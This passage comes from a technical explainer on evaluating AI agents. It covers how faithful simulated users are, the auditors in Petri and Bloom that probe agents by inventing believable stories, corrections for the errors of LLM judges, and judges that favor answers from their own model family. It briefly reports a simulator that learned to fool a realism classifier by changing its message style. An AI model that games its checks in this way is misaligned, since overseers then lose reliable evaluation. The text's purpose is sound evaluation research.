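In one task that shows what the index measures, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A human participant typed little more than a name and postcode when the agent asked who they were, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, explained that it couldn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those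 with simulators.

The participants were also acting out someone else's problem from a card, and a customer who has really lost $80 may be angrier. The measures of style and reaction rely largely on matching words and patterns, so they can miss sarcasm or count an expression of irritation that has nothing to do with the agent's mistake.

### Errors in both directions

Small general-purpose models playing the user can make the agent look worse than it is. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on τ-Bench 63.6% of the time with people as the user and 82.4–84.4% of the time with three frontier models. With two small Qwen3.5 models, its success rate was 16.0 and 14.9 points lower than with people. Replacing one of those small models with a frontier model would therefore raise the agent's score by more than 30 points without any change to the agent.

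The human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused it, the stronger agent could account for part of the difference between people and frontier simulators, and the shortfall with the small models would be larger than it appears.

Discarding the conversations that the simulator ruined may not solve the problem. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compared people with simulators based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The agent succeeded 40% of the time with a simulator that had no special preparation and 61% of the time with people. After removing failures caused by the user or the test environment, the rates were 53% and 75%, so the gap was 22 points instead of 21.

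Simulation can also mislead an analyst about the causes of failure. *Lost in Simulation* reports a manual review of 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people. The agent caused 48.9% of the failures with simulators. It caused only 24.5% of the failures with people, and the user caused 62.2%. *CUEing User Simulators*, which used GPT-5.6 Terra to assign the causes, attributes only 21% of the failures with people to the user. The two papers used different benchmarks and methods, but their estimates are so far apart that a developer can't assume either applies to their own agent.

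Changing the prompt is the easiest way to make a simulator more realistic, but the results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. *Lost in Simulation* reports that a simpler instruction, to use polite phrases sparingly, reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

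Giving simulators examples of real messages has a similar limitation. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), the examples made the wording of 11 of 12 models more like that of real users. But on each of three measures of how users react, only three of the ten models with complete results improved.

Training a small model to play users looks more promising. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained the 8-billion-parameter UserLM-2.0 on the users' side of real chatbot conversations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for both covering its task and sounding human. It did both in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model, passed the test for sounding human in only 10.2% of conversations.

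That test was fairly lenient, since a conversation passed if at least one of three classifiers rated it as more likely human than not. Its tasks were ordinary chatbot requests rather than customer-service cases with tools and policies. Specialized training can also produce poor simulators. The four specialized simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and the agent did worse with all of them than with people. The newer purpose-built simulators that Phan and colleagues tested came closer, with agent success rates within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

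### Training an agent on simulated conversations

Developers also use simulators to train agents, which takes far more conversations than testing them. In *UserRL* (2025), the open model Qwen3-32B plays the user during training because a closed model would have been too expensive, and GPT-4o plays the user in the final test. Simulator errors that barely affect a test score may do more damage in training, because training reinforces whatever the agent did in successful conversations. If the simulator always gives the delivery date without being asked, an agent that never looks it up still gets the full reward. Jain and Sandhu raise this concern, but they didn't train an agent to test it.

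In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different user simulators, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model, and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with an ordinary model playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

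A small simulator fine-tuned on human data was more useful for training than a larger role-playing model. Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on a benchmark of real requests, with language models as judges. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 63.3% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the assistant trained with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter simulator. Similarly, Phan and colleagues found that agents trained against their 9-billion-parameter simulator outperformed those trained against GPT-5.5 under all nine simulators reserved for testing.

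Making a simulated user harder to deal with does not necessarily make it more useful for training. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly hid sentences in a simulated customer's replies before the agent read them. Hiding about 40% of the sentences lowered one trained agent's success rate on τ²-Bench from 53.9% to 41.2%. Training agents with such gaps did not improve how well they handled them beyond the normal variation between runs. On a second benchmark, Bao and colleagues obtained a benefit only with a new training method, in which the agent keeps a record of what it needs and what is still missing.

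They hid sentences instead of using a smaller simulator because changing the model alters several things at once. In an exploratory test with simulators of 20 and 120 billion parameters, each agent at first did better with the simulator it had trained with. After further training, the order reversed, so simulator size was not a stable measure of how difficult a user was.

### Why auditors are different

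An auditor has a harder job than an ordinary simulated customer, who only has to present a case. It has to find a weakness, which can mean inventing a believable story, noticing when the target becomes suspicious and trying another approach. A weak auditor therefore makes the target look better than it is. Suppose the shop's agent pays an invalid refund in 20% of conversations with a convincing liar and never pays one to an unconvincing liar. If a strong auditor is convincing in 80% of its attempts and a weak one in 20%, the reported violation rate is 16% with the strong auditor and 4% with the weak one.

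Meridian Labs advises Petri users to choose a strong auditor that can reason well, and warns that a weak one is the most common cause of disappointing audits. The auditor also typically uses the most tokens, so following this advice means giving up the largest potential saving. Meridian Labs gives no measurements to support its warning, which appears to be based on experience with the tool.

In their work on Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give three models a known quirk, then tested whether Bloom could distinguish them from the same models without those prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios once, and four different models then carried them out. Opus 4.1 judged all the transcripts.

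The choice of auditor had a large effect. Opus 4.1 produced the clearest separation between quirky and normal models. For the quirk "increasing pep", in which the target becomes more energetic as the conversation goes on, GPT-5 produced a gap of only one point between the quirky and normal models on the ten-point scale for the presence of the behavior. The other three auditors produced gaps of about six points. A developer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was almost absent.

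GPT-5 was not a weak model at the time. Gupta and colleagues thought it was especially good at simulating technical environments, such as those for coding tests, while Opus 4.1 was especially good at drawing out behavior in conversation. The experiment therefore supports choosing an auditor to suit the behavior under test, and only indirectly supports paying for the strongest model. Opus 4.1 may also have had an advantage because it was carrying out its own scenarios and acting as the judge.

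Lower reasoning effort may carry risks too. In a separate test of whether models favor themselves, Gupta and colleagues varied the evaluator's reasoning effort, the number of example transcripts and the length of the conversations. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical, to measure how consistently the four target models were ranked. It was 0.66 when the number of examples varied, 0.63 when conversation length varied and 0.38 when effort varied. The evaluator filled several roles in that test, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from the auditor.

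Petri's scores for the audit itself can reveal some failures. Meridian Labs recommends checking whether the auditor failed or got stuck in a loop before reading anything about the target, and dropping or rerunning the audits that failed. This catches an auditor that breaks character or repeats itself, but one that competently tries a single obvious trick and then gives up could still pass.

A developer can save money by using a strong auditor to find a weakness and a cheaper simulator to measure it. If the auditor discovers that the refund agent gives in after a third complaint, the developer can write three complaints into the simulator's instruction card. Following the card takes much less skill than discovering the weakness, but the developer still has to check that the simulator makes all three complaints.

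### Setting a fidelity threshold

Jain and Sandhu propose a simple rule for choosing a simulator: set a minimum fidelity and take the cheapest model that reaches it. If C(U) is the cost of simulator U and q is the required score, the choice is

U*(q) = the U with the lowest C(U) such that UFS(U) ≥ q

In their results, the rule selects GPT-4.1 mini for a threshold of 75% (about $6 per 1,000 conversations), Gemma-31B for 84% (about $18) and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 86% (about $56). Together with Gemma-26B, these models form the *cost-fidelity frontier*, the set of models for which no alternative is both cheaper and more faithful. The rule never selects Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-35B or GPT-5.4 mini.

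The rule is reliable only if the judge scores the simulators accurately. Telecom tasks allow a partial check of the judge, because the simulator has to change settings on a simulated phone and the log records whether it did. Jain and Sandhu found that a required change was missing in 54 of 658 conversations. In 23 of those, the judge had passed the simulator on every criterion that applied. Including this check would lower the simulators' telecom scores by between 0.9 and 7 points. Their order would stay the same, but the lower scores could change which simulators pass a fixed threshold. Gemma-31B clears 84% by about half a point, so losing a little over two points in telecom would disqualify it.

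Judges of realism can be even less reliable. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and gave the reference dialogues they were supposed to match 0.772. A developer who required a score of 0.8 would have accepted the simulators but rejected the reference dialogues. The simulated users scored higher partly because their conversations were longer and the scoring criteria rewarded follow-up questions.

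Gul and colleagues also found that a language-model judge didn't reliably encourage realistic behavior, so they trained a classifier to distinguish real users from simulated ones. Within 75 training steps, the simulator learned to fool the classifier by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so they had to keep retraining the classifier on the simulator's latest conversations.

A developer can check directly for the errors that matter in a test rather than rely entirely on a judge. For the refund agent, a program can flag conversations in which the customer gives the delivery date before the agent asks about it, or gives a date different from the one on the card. A person can read a few dozen of the remaining conversations. For claims about real customers, Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard tasks from every domain, and reporting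 whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

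## Judging with a cheaper model

A judge can pass a conversation in which the agent broke the refund policy, or flag one in which the agent did nothing wrong. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of good conversations that it passes. A judge with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95% catches 80 of every 100 failures and raises five false alarms per 100 good conversations. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates because it can be high even when the judge catches no failures. If an agent fails in 10% of its conversations, a judge that passes all of them is 90% accurate.

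### From verdicts to a failure rate

Let p be the agent's true failure rate and q the share of conversations that the judge flags. Then

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

The first term counts the failures that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. If the refund agent fails in 10% of its conversations and the judge has a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95%,

q = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125

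Out of 1,000 conversations, the judge flags 80 of the 100 real failures and 45 of the 900 good conversations, so the measured failure rate is 12.5%. An analyst given the flagged transcripts would get 125, more than a third of which contain no failure, and would never see the other 20 failures.

This judge overstates failure rates below 20% and understates those above it. Its false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is (1 − TNR) / ((1 − TPR) + (1 − TNR)), which is 20% here. It would report a true rate of 40% as 35%, and a true rate of 1% as 5.75%. If a developer cut the agent's true failure rate from 10% to 1%, the reported rate would fall by only about half.

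Solving the equation for p removes the distortion:

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the example, that is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They call a correct answer "positive", so their TPR is the TNR here.

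A developer who only has to keep violations below a limit can instead convert it into a limit on how many conversations the judge flags, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the shop has promised to keep violations below 6%, this judge should flag fewer than 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 9.5% of conversations.

When code can verify some of the failures, only the judge's part of the result needs correcting. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed limits, adds the code-verified violations to a corrected estimate for the remaining runs. Suppose code finds forbidden refunds in 4% of the shop's conversations and the judge flags 9% of the rest. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers that 9% to 5.3%, and the total from 12.6% to 9.1%. *ScopeBench* reports the uncorrected figures as its main result and uses the corrected ones only as a check.

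That caution is sensible, because the developer has to estimate the judge's TPR and TNR from transcripts that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. With n judged conversations, m₁ labeled failures and m₀ labeled good transcripts, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

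For 1,000 conversations and 100 labels of each kind, this gives a 95% margin of about 5.9 points, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 4% to 16%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the TNR, because 90% of the conversations are good and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Labeling 30 failures and 170 good conversations instead would shrink the margin to 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to divide the remaining labels.

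For a single estimate, the developer might do better without the judge. If people labeled 200 conversations chosen at random, the margin would be about 4.2 points. Combining the two sources would be better still. In a method called PPI++, which Fiedler (2026) examines in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the estimate is

failure rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other conversations − judge's rate on the labeled sample)

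If the judge flags a larger share of the sample than of the other conversations, the sample probably contains too many failures, so the second term lowers the estimate. PPI++ sets the weight λ to minimize the variance. With the example's judge and 200 random labels, the margin would be about 3.3 points. But PPI++ generally needs new labels for every agent, while the Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse old ones as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

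### Comparing two agents

If a judge has the same TPR and TNR on agents A and B, the false alarms partly cancel out and the reported difference is

q_A − q_B = (TPR + TNR − 1) × (p_A − p_B)

The factor TPR + TNR − 1 is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge in the example has a J of 0.75, so if A fails in 10% of conversations and B in 6%, the judge reports failure rates of 12.5% and 9.5%. This keeps A and B in the right order but reduces the gap between them from four percentage points to three.

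A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. By a rough calculation, to detect this difference as reliably as with a perfect judge, the developer would need about 2.4 times as many conversations, or about 1.3 times as many with a judge that has a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 98%. In the earlier budget, each extra conversation costs about 26 cents for the target and half a cent for the cheap judge, so a weak judge can cost more in extra conversations than it saves in judging.

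The comparison can be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the two agents. Suppose B fails in 12% of its conversations, but its failures are subtler and the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge then flags 0.12 × 0.60 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 11.6% of B's conversations and 12.5% of A's, so B looks better although it is worse. Correcting both results with the error rates measured on A gives 10% for A and 8.8% for B. This increases B's false lead from 0.9 points to 1.2, because dividing by J enlarges any error that remains.

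Fiedler found such differences when he had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judge whether two smaller models had answered exam questions correctly. On mathematics, each judge did about equally well on both models' answers. On biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B, which is close to guessing. The figures for Gemma 4 31B were 0.53 and 0.18. In one of the biology comparisons, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked the worse model higher.

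In Fiedler's simulations, correcting the raw scores with shared error rates made them less accurate when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. A developer comparing two versions of the refund agent should therefore label transcripts from both and check that the judge's error rates are similar. The rates are more likely to be similar for two versions that share a model and differ by one instruction than for agents from different companies.

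### The strongest model or the narrowest question

Meridian Labs recommends the strongest available judge for Petri because the judge scores dozens of dimensions in a single pass, and a weaker judge's scores can be noisy enough to hide real differences between targets. It gives no measurements of that noise, but its argument about cost is sound because the judge reads each transcript only once. The finished 30-turn conversation in the earlier example is only about 6,000 tokens, although tool results and abandoned branches make a real Petri transcript longer.

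Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. In *AI Evals*, their collection of answers to students' questions, they recommend writing a code check wherever one will do and building a separate judge for each remaining type of failure. Each judge should answer one pass-or-fail question. They say the most common mistake is to make one judge look for too many kinds of error. It is easier to develop a judge's prompt with a powerful model. Once the judge works well, the developer can try cheaper models and measure how much accuracy is lost.

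One such question might be whether the refund agent promised a store credit that doesn't exist. The judge would need the agent's messages and the list of available credits, but not the rules for verifying a customer's identity. Husain and Shankar advise against giving every judge the full transcript by default, because irrelevant text can make the verdicts worse.

Both sides recommend starting with a strong model and disagree only about whether to replace it later. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in their tasks. People use Petri to look for problems they haven't yet identified, so they often have no labeled examples. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labels for each type of failure. At that rate, validating 35 dimensions would take 3,500 to 7,000 labels, and some behaviors may be too rare to supply enough examples. Without labels, nobody can tell how much accuracy a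 cheaper judge would lose, so the strongest model is a reasonable default. The shop's developers know which five failures they care about, and can use 500 to 1,000 labels to choose a judge that will grade thousands of conversations for every release.

Petri's judge gives scores from 1 to 10, whereas Husain and Shankar avoid such scales because people disagree about adjacent scores, such as a 3 and a 4. Meridian Labs advises users to pay more attention to differences between runs than to absolute scores, and to keep the scoring criteria unchanged. A judge that is consistently one point too harsh has little effect on a comparison but can change the result of a test with a fixed pass mark.

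Asking a judge narrower questions doesn't always improve its grading. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of grading open-ended answers on four benchmarks with expert scores. A single prompt containing the whole scoring guide did best. It reduced the average gap between judge and expert scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with the baseline judges. Splitting the guide into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

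That result applies to a judge that must combine its findings into one overall grade, such as the quality of an essay. Husain and Shankar want a separate verdict on each failure instead of one overall grade. Dev and colleagues also found that a checklist had no consistent advantage, but that it may help small models or tasks with many criteria. A developer who switches to a cheaper judge should therefore test the prompt's format along with the model.

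### How cheaper judges compare

For Bloom, Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same transcripts for the presence of 12 behaviors. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the model and the person rank the transcripts identically. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. Most of the other models were acceptable, but GPT-OSS 120B and o4-mini seemed less suitable.

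This is only weak evidence for paying for a strong judge. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompts by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they say this probably helped those two models. With only 40 transcripts, the rough 95% ranges overlap, at 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet. The test averaged only three or four transcripts per behavior, too few to show which judge is best for any particular behavior.

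A rank correlation also ignores constant errors. A judge that scored every transcript two points too low could still get a perfect correlation of 1, but it would miss many of the transcripts that should score at least 7, and the share of those transcripts is Bloom's main measure. Gupta and colleagues therefore grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus agreed with the human labels most consistently in the low and high groups, which is reassuring for finding clear cases but less reassuring for judging an agent whose failures are mostly borderline.

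Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran a much larger test of cheap judges. They compared two *decision models* with three inexpensive language models, using nine sets of human judgments and collecting 5,003 verdicts per judge. Decision models are general-purpose classifiers that, unlike PayPal's, can answer a new question without retraining. The two tested were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, a modified version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

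The table shows accuracy on three sets. The chemistry answers and health chatbot replies have yes-or-no criteria, while the learners' essays have five levels per criterion. An essay verdict counts as correct only if it exactly matches the level assigned by humans. The costs and times are totals for all nine sets.

| Judge | Chemistry | Health | Essays | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% | 13.4% | $0.06 | 29 seconds |
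| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% | 47.1% | $0.06 | 2.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% | 14.1% | $1.84 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% | 15.0% | $4.18 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% | 29.8% | $20.59 | 16 minutes |

The three language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev and 32 to 357 times as much as the Decider. Jev was significantly more accurate in four of its 27 comparisons with them and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five. The remaining comparisons don't prove that the judges are equally good, since only eight of Jev's other 19 had enough data to show that the difference was less than five points.

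Jev did best on yes-or-no questions, where it had three of its four leads. All four of its deficits were on sets with graded scales. This pattern fits Husain and Shankar's preference for pass-or-fail questions. The essays were especially hard because most of the judges were too strict. People put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. The Decider was far closer to the human ratings, but Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't identify why.

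The Decider's other strong result, 63.1% on a set of rated chatbot replies called HelpSteer2, is less impressive than it looks. A program that always gave the same answer would score 60.0%, though none of the language models reached 55%. The Decider's training data also included HelpSteer2 labels, possibly for some of the same replies.

Higher reasoning effort wasn't worth paying for. It raised costs by 25% for Luna, 33% for DeepSeek and 108% for Gemini, but changed each model's overall accuracy by at most half a point. A more expensive model from the same company didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.6 Terra cost eight times as much as Luna and was 2.1 points more accurate overall, but only 0.5 points more accurate without the essays. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3.4 points more accurate than the cheaper DeepSeek model, or 1.5 points without the essays. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost three times as much as Gemini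 3.8 Flash and was 1.8 points less accurate.

These results don't refute Meridian Labs' advice, because Rao and Callison-Burch tested no flagship model, and the more expensive Google and DeepSeek models were older than the cheap ones. The texts were also much simpler than an audit. The longest text in the seven sets with graded scales had 1,114 words, and none of the nine sets contained an agent's tool calls. The two studies are compatible if a stronger judge matters more for a long transcript with many things to assess than for one question about a short text. Neither tested that directly.

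A decision model would save only a little money on the refund test. Jev charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Judging 1,000 conversations of 10,000 input tokens each, with all five criteria in one request, would cost about $0.42 with Jev and $1.75 with GPT-6 Luna. Both amounts are small compared with the $262.50 for the target in the earlier budget. The difference matters much more to a company checking millions of real conversations or a developer testing hundreds of versions of a judge's prompt.

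### Judges that favor their own family

A judge may give higher scores to its own output, which researchers call *self-preference*, or to output from related models, which they call *family preference*. Both are hard to measure because when a GPT model gives GPT answers the highest scores, it may be biased, or the answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a simple comparison of scores can mix bias with real differences in quality.

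*Play Favorites* (2025) used a statistical model to separate judges' bias from the quality of the answers, and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers on one benchmark ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings of the same answers.

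Stronger judges may show more self-preference. *UDA* notes that larger and more capable models often do, and in *Play Favorites*, the older and weaker Claude models showed almost none. A developer who replaces a cheap judge with a strong one from the target model's family could therefore catch more failures overall but compare vendors less fairly. But the models in *Play Favorites* are several generations old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

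Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every judge it tested on tasks with images favored its own output. It also suggests that Qwen models favor other Qwen models, because nine of 12 scores for related models were positive. That evidence is weak, since chance alone would produce at least nine positive scores about 7% of the time if the scores were independent.

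*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used a stricter test and found no preference among judges for answers from their own model family. Three models from different families answered the same questions, and people and language models scored the answers. For each judge, the analysis measured how far an answer's score was above or below the average for that question, then subtracted the same figure for the human scores to remove real differences in quality. It also subtracted the average of the resulting figures for judges from other families. The remaining difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations for the Llama, Qwen and Sarvam families, which is indistinguishable from zero.

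In a pass-or-fail test, favoritism would appear as a difference in the judge's error rates between agents. Suppose two agents each fail in 10% of conversations, and the judge's TPR is 80% for one and 70% for the other, which belongs to the judge's own family. With a TNR of 95% for both, the reported failure rates are 12.5% and 11.5%. A difference in false alarms would distort the comparison more, because most conversations are good and each good one could produce a false alarm. If the TPR were 80% for both but the TNR were 98% for the related agent, its reported failure rate would be 9.8%, compared with 12.5% for the other agent.

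A judge from another vendor is most useful when a developer compares agents built on different vendors' models and the current judge is related to one of them. It is less useful for comparing two versions of an agent that use the same model, because any favoritism should affect both about equally. Husain and Shankar say using the agent's own model as the judge is usually fine for a narrow pass-or-fail question. They recommend trying a different model if the judge doesn't agree well enough with human labels.

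Using a judge from a different vendor doesn't guarantee that it will treat all agents equally. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large was far worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, though it is related to neither model. Gemma 4 31B had the same weakness, so family preference probably doesn't explain it. Judges from different vendors also make many of the same mistakes. The only direct way to find out whether a judge treats agents alike is to compare its grades with human labels for each agent. A cheaper but partial check is to have judges from two vendors grade the same transcripts and see whether the agents' ranking changes.

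### Testing a cheaper judge against human labels

Husain and Shankar recommend that one trusted expert label the transcripts for a given failure, and that the developer divide them into three sets. The training set, 10–20% of the labels, supplies examples for the judge's prompt. The development set, another 40–45%, is for comparing prompts and models. The test set contains the rest, and the developer should not use it until the judge is finished. Otherwise the judge may do well on the test set only because the developer has adjusted the prompt to those transcripts.

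Each of the last two sets should contain 30 to 50 failures and the same number of good transcripts. That is enough to reject a bad judge, but not to choose between two similar ones. If a cheap judge catches 32 of 40 failures, its TPR is 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. A strong judge that caught the same 32 failures and four more would have a TPR of 90%. But if the two judges were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would still occur 12.5% of the time, according to a standard sign test.

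To compare two judges more precisely, the developer can run both on a large set of transcripts and have people label only the ones where the judges disagree. When two pass-or-fail judges agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those transcripts can't show which judge is better. At the earlier prices, grading one criterion in 1,000 conversations costs about $76 with the strong model and $0.95 with the cheap one. If the judges disagree on 60 conversations, an expert has to read only those. The expert's labels show which judge makes fewer errors, but not the TPR or TNR of either, since both may have missed the same failures.

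Finding enough failures for the labeled sets can be difficult. If the agent invents a store credit in 2% of conversations, finding 80 examples would require about 4,000 random transcripts. Developers can look for likely cases instead, for example by searching for the word "credit". If they used only the judge under test to find failures, the set would contain none that the judge missed, and its TPR would appear to be 100%. Labels from a stronger model don't solve the problem either, because they only measure how well the judge imitates that model, as with PayPal's classifier.

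The cheap judge should also have its own prompt. A developer who perfects a prompt with a strong model and then switches to a cheap one gives the strong model the same advantage that Opus 4.1 had in Bloom's test. Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of model. When Rao and Callison-Burch added a fixed instruction and definitions of the two verdicts, Jev's accuracy on the chemistry answers rose by 10.7 points. The same addition raised the Decider's accuracy by 3.4 points on the chemistry answers but lowered it by 7.6 points on the health replies. Husain and Shankar note that automatic prompt tuning can take hundreds or thousands of trial verdicts, which is affordable with a cheap judge.

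How accurate the judge has to be depends on what happens after it flags a conversation. If an expert reviews every flag, false alarms waste time but don't change the final result, so the developer can accept a lower true negative rate in return for a higher true positive rate. False alarms matter more if the developer decides whether to ship a new version based only on the reported failure rate. With a true failure rate of 2% and a true negative rate of 95%, false alarms add 4.9 points to the reported rate, more than twice the rate of real failures.

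## How stable the scores are across runs and model versions

Suppose the shop runs its refund test in March and again in September, and the reported failure rate rises from 12.5% to 15.5%. The agent may have become worse, but the rise could also be chance, since conversations and verdicts vary from run to run, or it could come from a new version of the judge or the simulator. An evaluation is *repeatable* if running it again straight away gives nearly the same result, accurate if the result is right, and *comparable over time* if a score from March means the same as one from September. It can have any of these properties without the others.

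### Repeatable but wrong

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, at least three times each, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Nine of the models met the study's standard for consistency with a single score per essay, and the other three needed two. But the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it. Averaging more scores from the harshest judge would make its results steadier but still leave them 189 points too low on average. A developer who chose a judge by its correlation with human scores would miss these differences, because all 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56.

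Code checks can also have errors that more runs won't fix. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) ran four agents through 4,320 retail conversations from τ-Bench and recorded a success rate of 94.3%, when the correct figure was 65.5%. To find the right end state, τ-Bench's scoring function resets the database and carries out the reference solution in it, but it doesn't restore the agent's version. Chen's software requested a score after each conversation had ended, when the database already held the reference solution, so the function compared that solution with itself. The error also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest score at 98.0%, but its corrected score of 64.4% put it third, behind Qwen3.7-Plus at 73.1% and Qwen3.8-Max at 71.9%.

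### How much each kind of repetition helps

Repetition does reduce chance variation, which has three sources. Some scenarios are harder than others, the same agent behaves differently when it repeats a scenario, and the judge may score the same transcript differently. With n scenarios, k rollouts of each and m judgments per rollout, the variance of the mean score is

(scenario variance + rollout variance/k + judge variance/(k × m)) / n

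The square root of this is the standard error, and the 95% margin is about twice that. The formula assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the developer cares about and that the chance errors are independent. *CyclicJudge* (2026) derives a similar decomposition, in which each kind of noise shrinks with more data "at or above its hierarchy level". New scenarios therefore reduce all three terms, new rollouts reduce two, and new judgments reduce only one.

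Suppose the variances are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04. They add up to 0.22, the variance of a pass-or-fail score when the agent fails about a third of the time. With a judge variance of 0.04, two judgments of the same transcript disagree 8% of the time. The costs below assume the cheap simulator and judge from the earlier budget, with the mid-priced target.

| Design | Standard error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
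| 100 scenarios, one rollout, one judgment | 0.047 | $27 |
| 100 scenarios, one rollout, five judgments | 0.043 | $29 |
| 100 scenarios, five rollouts, one judgment each | 0.035 | $136 |
| 500 scenarios, one rollout, one judgment | 0.021 | $136 |

Extra judgments are cheap, but even an unlimited number would lower the standard error only to 0.042. Adding new scenarios lowers it most. Running a new scenario costs no more than repeating an existing one, though somebody has to write it.

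Repeated rollouts are more useful for comparing two agents on the same scenarios. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each question. If every scenario is equally hard for both agents, the scenario variance cancels. The standard error of the difference is then 0.049 with 100 scenarios run once. Running each scenario five times reduces it to 0.022, the same as running 500 scenarios once. In practice, some scenarios are harder for one agent than for the other, so the benefit is smaller.

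The developer needn't repeat every scenario equally often. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times, the scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages and were stable in those that almost always or almost never produced the behavior. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a pilot run to find the noisy tasks and gives them more of the remaining rollouts. This reduced the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average compared with an equal split. The paper's experiments allowed 8 to 64 rollouts per task, however, and with only five, a pilot would use up many of them.

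### More samples or a better judge

A cheap judge leaves money for more conversations, but more conversations don't remove its bias:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

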